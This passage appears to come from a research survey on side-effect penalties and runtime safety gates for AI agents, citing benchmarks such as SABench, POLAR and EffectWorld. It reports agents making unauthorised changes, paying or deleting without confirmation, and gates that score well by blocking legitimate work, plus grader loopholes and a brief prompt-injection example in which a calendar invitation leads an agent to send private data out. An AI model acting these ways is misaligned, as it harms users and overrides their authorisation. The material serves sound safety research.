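where U is the agent's own score for the action. Ties go to the baseline. After the action, the gate receives a loss between 0 and 1, which records how bad the outcome was, and adjusts the weight:

λ ← λ + η(loss − α)

The target α is the average loss that the operator will accept, and η is the step size. The correction is made after every executed action and affects only the gate. Constrained training corrects its weight with nearly the same rule, but it does so after a batch of rollouts, and the correction affects the model's parameters.

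The disk-space task shows how the rule behaves over time. Suppose the agent gets the same request repeatedly and always proposes all three options, with the side effects from the earlier table as Δ. The loss is 1 if the user's notes disappear and 0 otherwise. The target is 0.1, the step size is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. Each deletion of the notes raises λ by 0.09. After five deletions λ is 0.45, which is above the 0.375 at which clearing the cache becomes the best option, so the gate starts clearing the cache. But each harmless action lowers λ by 0.01, so after eight of them λ is 0.37 and the gate deletes the notes again. From then on it deletes them once in every ten requests. This meets the 10% target exactly, but only because λ keeps falling until the gate allows another deletion. With a target of 0, λ would never fall, and the deletions in this example would stop after the fourth. In a more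 varied environment, λ could then climb until the agent did almost nothing.

Overman and Bayati prove a bound on the average loss over the first T actions:

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

λ₀ is the starting weight, and λ̄ (lambda-bar) is the weight above which the baseline beats every other candidate in every state. The proof is short. Adding up all the updates shows that the average loss equals α + (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT), where λ_T is the weight after T actions. That weight can't exceed λ̄ + η, because once it has passed λ̄ the gate runs only the baseline, the loss is 0 and the weight comes down. Substituting λ̄ + η for λ_T gives the bound.

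The bound can take many actions to become useful. In the disk-space task, λ̄ is 7, the weight at which asking becomes preferable to clearing the cache. With the step size and target both set to 0.1, the theorem guarantees an average loss below 0.81 after 100 actions and below 0.171 after 1,000. A larger step size tightens the bound in fewer actions but makes λ fluctuate more.

The theorem makes no assumption about which situations the agent will meet, and it holds even if an adversary chooses them. Its other assumptions are more demanding:

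- The baseline must never cause a loss. Asking the user meets this condition in the disk-space task, but an agent steering a car has no equally safe way to do nothing.
- The overseers' scores must differ at least slightly between the baseline and every other candidate. Otherwise no λ is large enough to rule out a harmful action that looks exactly like the baseline.
- The gate must receive the true loss after every action. Overman and Bayati show that a bounded delay only adds a term that shrinks over time, as does random error that averages out to zero. A judge with a consistent blind spot can push the true loss permanently above the target.

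The last condition is probably the hardest to meet on a real computer. If the user discovers the missing notes a month later, the gate will have recorded a series of harmless actions and lowered λ after each one. The guarantee also covers only a long-run average, and Overman and Bayati consider the method a poor fit for very rare catastrophes.

Good overseers make the required weight smaller. If the agent never gains more than B by departing from the baseline, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ (kappa), a weight of B/κ is enough to exclude harm. In the disk-space task, that weight is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the overseers rated the loss of the notes at only 0.1, the weight would be 10, and the gate would then also block clearing the cache.

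Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was in the game. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers, each responsible for one concern, such as honesty or fairness. The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted violations beyond that minimum. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

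| Rule | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

A target of 10% roughly halved the violations, and the average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. Rewards varied by seven or eight points between runs, so the true drop could be larger or close to zero. Violation rates came close to their targets much sooner than the worst-case bound guarantees. However, the conditions favoured the gate. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations in every available action, and those judgements determined both the baseline and the loss. The gate therefore always had immediate feedback and a baseline with zero loss.

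### One step or the whole path

When an action's effects depend on later actions, a rule that scores one action at a time can interrupt a harmless plan or allow every step of a harmful one. Suppose the agent plans to move the user's notes to a temporary folder, delete the old folder and then move the notes back. The plan frees disk space and harms nothing. A one-step gate might allow the move but block the deletion, leaving the notes in the temporary folder, where the next routine cleanup would delete them. Now suppose the agent moves the notes there for no good reason and later clears all temporary files. The gate allows both actions because the move is reversible and the cleanup looks routine, and the user loses the notes.

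A penalty in the training reward can tell these two paths apart. If the designer measures the side effect at the end of the rollout, the completed plan has a small side effect and the careless path has a large one. If the designer penalises each step, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ(rₜ − λdₜ)

where rₜ is the task reward at step t, dₜ the side effect and γ the discount factor. A one-step gate maximises rₜ − λdₜ for the current step alone. Under the sum, moving the notes is a bad action even though its own side effect is nearly zero, because of what tends to follow. The agent can therefore learn not to start down that path. It can learn this only if the harmful ending occurred in training.

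The Q-values in the original AUP penalty also account for expected future reward. If overseers' scores replace them, the gate accounts for an action's later effects only as far ahead as each overseer's score does.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give an example in which failure becomes unavoidable well before it is visible. A shopping agent has a budget of $50 and seven items in its cart, worth $469.89. It may remove five items before checkout. One agent, running on Llama-3.1-8B, removed items priced at $68.50, $23.95, $14.47, $34.00 and $209.99, and checked out at $118.98. The third removal made failure certain, because the two cheapest items then left in the cart cost $50.99 together. A gate that checked only whether each step brought the cart closer to the budget would have allowed that removal, because it lowered the total like all the others.

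They found the same problem in the timing of interventions in a driving experiment. They trained a monitor to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and combined it with a recovery driver that completed 81.9% of the routes when it drove alone. The combination hardly improved on the unguarded agents, because the monitor often handed over control too late for the recovery driver to steer away.

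After a gate blocks an action, the agent still has to find another way to proceed. *SiLR* (2026) argues that, once something has gone wrong, a gate's rule for admitting actions matters more than its strictness. A gate that admits only actions that lead directly to a fully safe state would block the first step of a two-step repair. *Cordon* (2026) avoids some half-finished tasks by treating each task as one transaction. It delays irreversible effects until it can check the whole task, and before then it can roll back changes in a median time of about 4 milliseconds. Excluding time spent waiting for approval, tasks finished about a quarter faster than under ordinary execution. Delay works for an email that can wait until the end of the task, but it helps less when the agent needs a reply to continue.

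DreamGuard uses less computation to handle long paths. It carries a compressed record of the rollout from step to step and considers both the immediate danger of an action and signs that danger has been building up. In one example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and then creates a public link, and each step looks routine. On the benchmark for such gradual risks, the gate intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe rollouts, compared with 34.8% on a benchmark with mostly immediate dangers.

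### Gates that forecast consequences

Pandya and colleagues build a gate, called ReGuard, around the question of whether the agent could still avoid failure after a given action. They define the value of a state as

V(s) = max over policies of min over time of margin(sₜ)

The margin is the distance from failure, such as the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle. The formula gives the smallest margin the agent would reach if it acted as carefully as possible. If this value is positive after an action, a safe path still exists and the gate allows the action. Otherwise, the gate replaces the action with one from a fallback policy trained only to stay safe. Pandya and colleagues train the monitor and the fallback policy together by reinforcement learning in a simulator. This training lets the gate account for later steps, and the same gate can protect different agents without changing their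 weights.

ReGuard brought seven of eight shopping carts under budget, as did GPT-4o without ReGuard's training, while three small Llama models each managed four or five. When ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, successful trips rose from 44.9% to 64.2% and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, though the gate intervened in 62.1% of steps. Failures fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%, when the driver listened only to urgent warnings. The monitor also tended to overestimate how well its fallback policy could recover. The method needs a simulator with reliable outcomes, which exists for a toy car and a small shop but not for most of what people do on computers.

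*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) intervenes before the agent has chosen an action. Its gate runs on the server that supplies the agent's tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and external software. After each tool call, the gate predicts the next state and labels it safe, critical or unsafe. A critical state is harmless in itself but gives the agent the means to cause serious harm. If the label is unsafe, the gate blocks the call. It also removes risky tools from the list the agent will receive at the next step. In one example, an agent logs in as administrator to complete a task and could now switch off the firewall. The gate removes that tool from the list, and the agent configures the specific ports it needs instead.

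The gate often made agents safer without making them much less useful. On ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks with accidental risks, the safety rate of a GPT-4o agent rose from 42% to 99%, while the share of tasks it completed usefully fell from 25% to 22%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost more usefulness, falling from 54% to 42% as its safety rate rose from 63% to 94%. On a benchmark that Wang and colleagues designed to tempt agents into acquiring unnecessary powers, GPT-4o-mini became both safer and more useful, perhaps because the shorter tool list helped it return to the task. On a third benchmark, AgentHarm, the gate wrongly refused about 1% of harmless requests.

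The gate also lowered the running cost. A set of ToolEmu runs cost $2.42 without it and $1.50 with it, including two cents for the gate itself. The agent made 382 calls instead of 584, so part of the saving came from work that the gate cut short. The safety figures call for some caution because Wang and colleagues trained the gate on tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, although on different tasks. On a benchmark not used in training, the average safety score rose from 31.2% to 77.6%, a large improvement but well short of 99%. An incomplete prediction can also leave a dangerous tool on the list. Wang and colleagues rely on the second check, when the agent calls the tool, to catch such cases.

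### Matching the check to the action

Checking everything with equal care wastes time on harmless actions. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a gate that chooses how much checking each action deserves. It can run the action directly, verify it with another program, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy), ask the user to clarify the request, seek human approval or abstain. For each option that is possible, it calculates

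cost = γ × p × c + a × computing + b × human effort

and picks the lowest. Here p is the estimated probability that the action is wrong, c is the seriousness of the consequences if it is, and γ is the share of errors that would remain after the check. The weights a and b convert computing and human effort into the same units as harm. The gate also takes account of reversibility. It tries reversible changes in a sandbox and reserves approval for changes that are difficult or impossible to undo.

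Suppose, with the paper's standard settings, that clearing the cache and deleting the whole folder each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and that the consequences of an error are scored 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. Clearing the cache directly has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Verifying it first would bring the penalty to about 0.028, most of it for computing, so the gate runs the command directly. Deleting the folder directly has an expected penalty of 0.18, compared with about 0.096 for verifying first and about 0.061 for seeking approval, so the gate refers the command to a person. A gate that used only the probability of error would treat both commands the same way.

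Zhang and colleagues compared decision rules in a simulation with 20 random seeds and 120,000 test actions per seed. A serious failure in the table means at least one wrong action with a consequence of 0.45 or more in a rollout of 20 actions. All the rules except the first two used the same amount of computing, and verifying everything used about twice as much.

| Rule | Rollouts with a serious failure | Actions sent for approval | Rollouts with no errors |
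|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything directly | 32.8% | 0% | 29.5% |
| Verify everything | 15.5% | 0% | 58.8% |
| Prioritise by probability of error | 14.8% | 6.9% | 48.8% |
| Prioritise by probability × consequence | 5.8% | 12.6% | 46.3% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% | 47.0% |
| CASEL with verification as its only check | 15.5% | 0% | 46.6% |
| CASEL with a risk budget for each rollout | 11.8% | 4.3% | 45.8% |

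Most of the benefit came from considering consequences and using stronger checks for actions that are hard to reverse. The full cost formula did slightly worse on serious failures than simply multiplying probability by consequence, but it interrupted people about 30% less often.

The risk budget was meant to account for the whole path. It added up the estimated risk of directly executed actions and required a check once the total reached a limit. With the same amount of compute, it made results worse, because once a rollout had used up its budget, its remaining checks went to low-risk actions. A running total records what has happened so far but doesn't predict where the path leads.

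These figures rank the rules under assumed conditions and don't predict how much harm a real agent would do. For instance, Zhang and colleagues assumed that approval removes 96% of errors and a sandbox trial removes 85%. When they made every check half as effective, CASEL's rate of serious failures rose to 21.0%.

### How much the forecasts contribute

The designers of a gate usually report whether it made agents safer, but this doesn't show whether its forecasts were the reason. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four agent models. Each agent worked without forecasts, with forecasts it could choose to consult, or with a gate that used forecasts to block actions.

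In office-style digital tasks, the gate raised the safety score of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. Task completion fell by 8.4 points for one model and 4.7 for another, and hardly changed for the other two. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for one model, from 20.4% to 33.0%, and fell for the other three. Tasks took about 6.3 times as many tokens with the gate in the digital setting and about 3.2 times as many in the household one. Optional forecasts lowered the safety score of two models in the digital tasks.

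The forecasts were often unreliable. Several prediction models detected far fewer risks when forecasting beyond the next action, but their overall accuracy did not reflect this because most actions were safe. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately inverted the gate's forecasts, one agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. A gate can evidently get a high safety score by obstructing nearly everything.

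They also replaced the forecasts with the results of running each proposed action in a sandbox. The agent scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. Even with accurate information about the next action, the gate did not prevent later steps from breaking the rules.

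## What must each version be able to represent?

A side-effect penalty depends on the state of the world, the baseline, the effect of the action, what the user authorised, and what the agent has already changed. A training penalty and a runtime gate get this information from different places and at different times.

A training environment can measure an action's effect afterwards by comparing copies of the environment, and it can use facts that the agent never sees. For example, in Kovalenko and Redchych's environment, a checking program reads each tool's effect label, which is hidden from the model by default. After training, the model has to infer danger from only the request, the tool descriptions and the results so far. A gate works with live state and has to predict the effect before the action runs, unless it can try the action in a dry run or take a snapshot to restore later.

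| What the penalty needs | Training environment, after the action | Trained model, when proposing an action | Runtime gate, before the action runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Full copies from before and after | Whatever appears in its context | Live state, as far as the gate can read it |
| Baseline | A second copy without the agent | Nothing explicit, only the effect of training on its weights | A forecast of doing nothing, or a fixed safe alternative |
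| Effect of the action | Measured by comparing copies | Inferred from tool descriptions and earlier results | Forecast, or measured in a dry run |
| What the user authorised | Written into each task by its designer | Inferred from the request | Inferred from the request, or obtained by asking |
| Accumulated effects | Measured in the final state or summed over steps | Inferred from the history in its context | A running record that the gate must keep |

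### The state of the world

A resettable copy contains everything the penalty might need, but a grader detects only the changes that its designers thought to compare. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested the graders of two simulated workplaces by adding an unrequested change to correct runs. In one task in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who still owe money for a dinner. The correct run sends three requests, but AppWorld's tests also passed a run that sent one of them twice, because the tests matched requests to coworkers without counting the requests.

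Three published training methods appear to include this task, and each would give both runs the maximum reward. With GRPO, the two runs would have the same advantage, so training would not discourage the duplicate. Abrich audited 16 kinds of AppWorld task. Repeating the last change altered the data in five of them, and the tests missed it in two of those five. With a count added, the tests caught every duplicate and still passed every correct run.

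WorkArena, where agents fill in forms in business software, had a different gap. A script on the page recorded changes to fields outside the task, but submitting the form loaded a new page and erased the record. When the grader checked only after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field. Abrich chose the changes after reading the graders' code, so the results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make changes that the graders miss.

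A runtime gate has to track a world that nobody can reset, using information that may be wrong. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent that pays an invoice but never receives the confirmation. A gate that relied on confirmations would treat the invoice as unpaid and might allow a second payment. Restoring a snapshot of the agent's files would not help, because it would not bring the money back.

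### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. It requires only a record of that state, which a gate can often get from a snapshot. But the penalty covers every change since that moment, including changes that other people made. In their example, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the customer ate the sushi, the change would be irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid a penalty. On a computer, the same baseline could encourage an agent to delete a document that the user saved while the agent was working.

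The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The disk-space grader described earlier used this baseline. A gate has no second copy of the real world, so it would have to predict what everyone else would have done without the agent, over a period that grows with every step.

This baseline also creates an incentive that Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact. After collecting the reward, the agent can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

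The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. AUP uses this baseline, which suits a gate because the gate has to predict only one idle step from the present. The agent is penalized for each change only once, so it gains nothing by offsetting. But a comparison immediately after the action misses delayed effects. If the agent schedules a job that will delete the user's notes two steps later, the notes still exist in both states. When the job runs, it deletes the notes in the baseline as well, because doing nothing at that step would not have stopped it.

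The remedy is to continue both states into the future with the agent idle, and compare the two sequences. For anything worth protecting, the value of a state s becomes

RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ V(sₖ)

where sₖ is the state after k idle steps from s, V is the value at each step and γ is the discount factor. Suppose V is 1 while the notes exist and 0 afterwards, and γ is 0.9. Without the scheduled job, RV is 1. With it, the notes exist only at k = 0 and k = 1, so RV is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The loss is 0.81, compared with 1 for deleting the notes immediately. A job set to run after 30 steps would cost only about 0.04, so with a discount factor this low an agent can postpone damage cheaply. A gate that used this method would also need two forecasts of the future for every proposed action.

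A milder version of an action is sometimes a more useful alternative to compare it with than doing nothing. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes an insurance charge for each action an agent takes and uses this kind of comparison. It compares sending an email with saving a draft, and deleting a database table with logging the proposed deletion. The contract fixes these defaults in advance so that the agent's operator can't wait to see the charge and then pick whichever default gives the lowest one.

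### Which actions have side effects?

Measuring every action would be slow, so a gate needs a rule for which ones to measure. Chen calls an action side-effect-bearing if it meets two conditions. Compared with doing nothing, it must change the likely future of at least one external item listed in the contract, such as a financial ledger, a database, a message to someone else or a security permission. The agent must also be unable to reverse the change by itself, freely and instantly, within agreed limits on time and cost. Internal reasoning and generating text do not count.

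If the user's files are on the list, deleting the only copy of the notes meets both conditions. Creating an empty temporary file probably meets only one, because the agent can delete it immediately. Clearing the cache counts as side-effect-bearing if the programs need longer to rebuild it than the contract allows, such as an hour when the limit is a minute. The definition is precise, but someone still has to write the list and choose the limits.

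### POLAR: searching for a way to undo

The gate in *POLAR* blocks a change unless it can find a sequence of tool calls that would undo the change. The search uses the current state and a set of relations between tools. The gate rebuilds the state at every turn from the database and the record of executed calls, and a person writes the relations for each domain.

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
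| Exact inverse | Another tool restores the previous value | w |
| Conditional undo | The agent can undo the change while some condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool repairs the change at a cost | w × (1 − loss) |
| Consumption | The call uses up something the agent cannot replace | 0 |
| External effect | The call reaches someone outside the system | 0 |

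Here w is the author's confidence in the relation, between 0 and 1, and the loss is a fixed estimate of the remaining cost, such as a cancellation fee.

Suppose the agent proposes to move the user's notes to another folder and then clear the cache. The gate starts with the last call and looks for a way to undo it. Rebuilding the cache is a compensation, which scores 0.855 with w at 0.95 and a loss of 0.1. Moving the notes back is an exact inverse and might score 1. The undo sequence is therefore to rebuild the cache and then move the notes back.

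The score for the whole sequence is its lowest step score, here 0.855. The gate blocks anything below 0.80, so it allows the proposal. If the agent proposes deleting the notes, the gate might find an undo that works only with a backup. The call can pass if the current state contains a backup. Otherwise the score is 0, and the gate blocks the call and reports which step failed.

*POLAR* tested the gate with six agent models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It compared the gate with having no gate and with a gate in which a language model judged each proposed change. The judge was adapted from an earlier method and read the history of the task. The table shows the average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two of the 18 combinations of model and company.

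| Agent and company | No gate | Language-model judge | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 0.291 | 0.402 | 0.473 |
| gpt-oss-120B, shop | 0.455 | 0.401 | 0.213 |

POLAR's gate beat the judge with all six models in the airline setting, but in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting overall. It also beat having no gate in eight of the 18. In the shop setting, it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may legitimately request.

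The airline results are also limited evidence for searching for an undo sequence. In a separate test with one of the models, the gate recognised only exact inverses. The airline had none, so the gate blocked nearly every change, but the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when the gate used all the relations. Many of the changes that agent attempted must have been mistakes, and the tests do not show that the search works better than refusing almost everything. The reward also measures completed tasks, not prevented harm.

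### Effect labels in the Model Context Protocol

Writing relations for every pair of tools takes work, and the person who writes them has to understand the tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, developers can attach much simpler effect labels to their own tools. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes four yes-or-no labels:

- whether the tool only reads
- whether its changes may be destructive
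- whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe
- whether the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties

If a developer omits them, the default is to assume the worst, so an unlabelled tool counts as possibly destructive.

The protocol does not enforce the labels, so a tool labelled read-only can still delete files. Software that connects an agent to tools must treat the labels as untrusted unless it trusts the server that supplies them. The software most often uses the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. If a user asks an agent to clean up old files and the agent chooses a deletion tool, the software can show the user a list of the files first. However, a label covers a whole tool, so a general shell tool has the same label whether the command lists files or deletes them.

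Trofimov and Novikov counted the labels on 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers in the protocol's official registry in July 2026. They found at least one label on 74.0% of the tools, but a single publisher supplied 45.0% of all the tools and set all four labels on every one. Only 52.8% of the remaining tools had any label. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports still lower coverage in a smaller sample, with no labels on 58.8% of 2,766 tools.

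The label for destructive changes is informative only if a tool can change something. In the census, 12.9% of tools had an informative label, either destructive or non-destructive, and 3.1% were marked destructive. Excluding the dominant publisher hardly changes either figure. For the 26.0% of tools with no labels at all, a gate that follows the defaults has to treat a weather lookup as cautiously as a deletion.

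Even complete labels would leave out much of what a gate needs. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the labels cannot express how to undo a call, whether a dry run is available, or how to find out if an earlier call took effect. A gate like POLAR's could use the labels to skip read-only tools, but someone would still have to write the relations.

### What the user authorised

Even a perfect forecast doesn't show whether a change is a side effect. Deleting a folder destroys the same files whether the user asked the agent to free space or to delete that folder. Only the authorisation differs, and POLAR's score leaves it out. *POLAR* includes a variant that checks the user's last three messages for words such as "yes" or "please" before it allows an irreversible call, but this check's reliability is untested.

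*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures unauthorised changes directly with SABench, a benchmark of 201 simulated office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The designers wrote down in advance which changes the user had authorised in each task. After a run, a program lists every change that took effect and calculates

side effects = changes made − (authorised changes + routine bookkeeping)

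where the minus sign means removing items from the list. Routine bookkeeping covers very little, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models tested also added a comment to a linked support ticket, which counts as a side effect because the user had not mentioned the ticket.

The request is ambiguous in 45 of the tasks. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice has sent two with that subject. The authorised set for these tasks is empty because the agent should ask what the user means. Forwarding either email counts as a side effect, even if the agent guesses correctly.

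Side effects occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous tasks and 8.4% on other tasks, even though every model had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous. Ambiguous tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but accounted for 57% of the runs with side effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest overall rate, at 5.5%, and Qwen 3.5 Plus had the highest, at 25.9%. Newer models have replaced several of those tested, so these rates may be out of date.

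The two kinds of task are not strictly comparable, because almost any change counts against the agent on an ambiguous task. But the email example shows that a better measure of distance would not solve the problem. Forwarding the right email and forwarding the wrong one both send one message to one person, and neither can be undone, so a penalty based only on the size or reversibility of the change would score them equally.

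Links between records also made side effects more likely. They occurred in 22.1% of runs when the target belonged to something larger, such as a recurring meeting, and in 21.0% when related records were spread across several tools, compared with 9.4% for isolated targets. An agent asked to cancel one meeting may cancel the whole series, and a gate can catch this only if it represents which of the two the user meant.

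People do not always agree on what a request permits. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 possible changes from its tasks. On 28 of the changes, there was no majority for yes or no. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times. The overall rate also depends on which changes are counted. It falls from 15.2% to 7.6% if only changes visible to outsiders are included.

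Authorisation is probably the hardest of the five requirements because a larger forecast or a more complete snapshot does not show which changes the user authorised. A designer can write the authorised changes into a training task and penalise everything else, but the trained model has to infer what a new user has authorised from their request. A gate usually has no better evidence than that request, although it can stop the action and ask the user.

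On 115 of the SABench tasks, including all the ambiguous ones, three models were instructed to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. Side effects fell by 52% to 71%, but task completion also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points. Between 5% and 12% of runs still had side effects, perhaps partly because the instruction was in the prompt and no gate enforced it.

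### Effects that accumulate

Suppose a gate blocks any action with a side effect above 0.5, and the agent deletes ten project folders one at a time. Each deletion has a side effect of 0.1, so the gate allows all ten. If the effects add up, the total is 1.0, which is twice the limit and more than the 0.9 for deleting the folder with the user's notes. The stepwise baseline contributes to the problem because it measures each deletion from a state where the earlier folders are already gone.

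A training penalty handles this case more easily. If the environment penalises each step, the ten penalties add up to 1.0. Comparing the environment with an untouched copy at the end gives the same total. POLAR's score does not accumulate, because it uses only the weakest step. Ten repairable changes that each score 0.855 still score 0.855 together, however much work the repairs would take in total.

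Chen's remedy for a gate is a running budget:

allow the action only if c ≤ B, then set B ← B − c

where B is the remaining budget and c is a cautious upper estimate of the action's cost. With a starting budget of 0.5, the gate allows five of the deletions and stops the sixth. If all the estimates are high enough with probability 1 − δ, then the true total stays within the starting budget with at least that probability. The guarantee therefore depends on the forecasts. A budget can also backfire, as it did in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues.

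Chen also gives a way to charge for actions so that splitting a large one into small ones saves nothing. The gate records the total exposure E so far, such as the number of folders deleted, and charges

Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

for an action that adds ΔE, where Φ is any function that starts at 0 and never decreases. The intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so ten separate deletions cost exactly as much as one deletion of all ten folders. This works only if the gate counts all of them in the same account. An agent that starts a new session or delegates some of the deletions to another agent can escape the charge, unless the account covers those too.

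Adding up scores still misses cases in which only the combination of actions causes damage. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Each booking fits the budget alone, but together they exceed it. The agent cancels the hotel, which leaves the user with a non-refundable flight.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) assigns each tool a fixed risk score of 0, 1 or 4 and prefers plans with a low total, so an agent will search and read before it resorts to deleting. But the paper acknowledges that fixed scores miss dangerous combinations. Model Context Protocol gives the example of an agent that can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send messages. An attacker could hide an instruction in a calendar invitation and get the agent to send the private data out. One proposed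 safeguard records when the agent has read untrusted text and then requires approval for any action that could send data outside.

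## Does a penalty learned in training carry over to new tools?

Caution seems to carry over well to new tasks with familiar tools, but much less reliably to new tools. An agent that has learned not to delete the user's notes might therefore be careful when it tidies a photo folder with the same shell commands, but careless with an online shop's ordering system it has never used. Further training for some other purpose could also weaken what the agent learned from the penalty. The main evidence on this is encouraging, although it comes from a method that uses no reward penalty.

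### From office tools to an online shop

Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated environment, EffectWorld, in which every tool has one of four effect types: pure, read, write or destructive. Each type implies a rule. An agent shouldn't call a pure tool to work out something it already knows, or repeat a read when nothing has changed. It should read a record before writing to it. Before a destructive action, it should propose the action and wait for the user to confirm. A separate flag records whether repeating a call duplicates its effect, as sending an email twice does.

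These declarations let a program called the replay verifier check a rollout without a human or a second language model. It reruns the recorded calls on a fresh copy of the environment and looks for unconfirmed destructive calls, duplicated writes, and writes to records the agent had not read. A task counts as a success only if there are no such violations, the requested changes and no others took place, and the final answer contains the required facts. During the tests, a scripted user answers the agent's questions and confirms its proposals.

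The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and 18 office tools for contacts, calendars, email and task lists. Kovalenko and Redchych used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate correct rollouts, about 6,000 from EffectWorld and 15,000 from public collections. Its instructions stated the main rules in words, but the model could not see the effect types.

On 498 new tasks of the kinds used in training, the original model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls and the fine-tuned model made almost none. A harder set of 775 tasks added eight new kinds of request and six irrelevant tools. On this set, violations fell from roughly 116 to 3 (0.15 to 0.004 per task), and the success rate rose from 51.7% to 81.5%.

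These figures somewhat overstate how careful the model became, because the scripted user confirms any proposal, even one to change the wrong record. On tasks that asked for a reply to someone who had never written, the original model succeeded 74.5% of the time and the fine-tuned model 19.1%. Both failed every task that required asking which of two contacts with the same first name the user meant.

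The test of new tools used an online shop with 17 tools and 547 tasks. The shop's tools shared no names, arguments or record types with the office tools, but the same rules applied. The destructive actions in the shop were buying, cancelling and refunding.

| Result in the shop | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 74.4% | 82.6% |
| Unnecessary calls per task | 0.86 | 0.63 |
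| Tasks that changed something outside the goal | 2.2% | 7.7% |
| Unconfirmed destructive calls | 7 | 24 |

The model became more efficient with tools it had never seen, but also less careful. Success on purchases fell from 75% to 32%, because it often paid without asking. In one case, a fine-tuned model made a confirmed purchase, then placed the order twice more because the user was unhappy with the wording of its answer. Success at changing a delivery address also fell by about half, because fine-tuned models didn't read the order first.

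### Attempts to make the caution transfer

Kovalenko and Redchych tried several changes to the training. Some altered the examples the model imitated from the start. Others trained the fine-tuned model further, and the fair comparison for these is a control given the same amount of extra imitation training.

| Training | Unconfirmed destructive calls | Successful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 24 | 82.6% |
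| With effect labels and some renamed tools | 19 | 83.9% |
| With examples of declining when a tool is missing | 42 | 77.9% |
| With examples of declining when a tool is unsuitable | 64 | 73.9% |
| Control: extra imitation training | 24 | 83.7% |
| Preference training | 5 | 67.1% |
| Lowering the probability of bad actions | 16 | 62.9% |

The most direct remedy was to tell the model what each tool does by writing the effect type into the tool descriptions. The researchers also replaced the tools' names with synonyms in a third of the EffectWorld rollouts. Successful purchases rose from 32% to 50%. Unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, but this drop was not statistically significant.

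Another remedy taught the model to decline tools that match the topic of a request but can't do the job, such as a mortgage calculator for a question about compound interest. On a separate benchmark, this restored the model's original ability to turn down unsuitable tools. In the shop, however, it led to 64 unconfirmed calls, and success on refunds of delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the model had learned to choose more sharply between calling and declining, and had lost the intermediate step of asking for confirmation.

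Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of possible next actions at the same point in a task, making the better one more likely. Some pairs contrasted asking for confirmation with going ahead. After DPO, only 5 unconfirmed calls remained, but success was 16.6 points below the control.

The method closest to a penalty lowered the probability of bad actions directly. Unconfirmed calls fell to 16, but success also fell by 20.8 points, with the largest losses where a legitimate action resembled one the training had discouraged. For instance, the training discouraged handling several items one at a time when a single call could handle them all. In the shop, success at adding several items to the cart then fell from 96% to 30%. The model apparently did apply what it learned in training to new tools, but too broadly.

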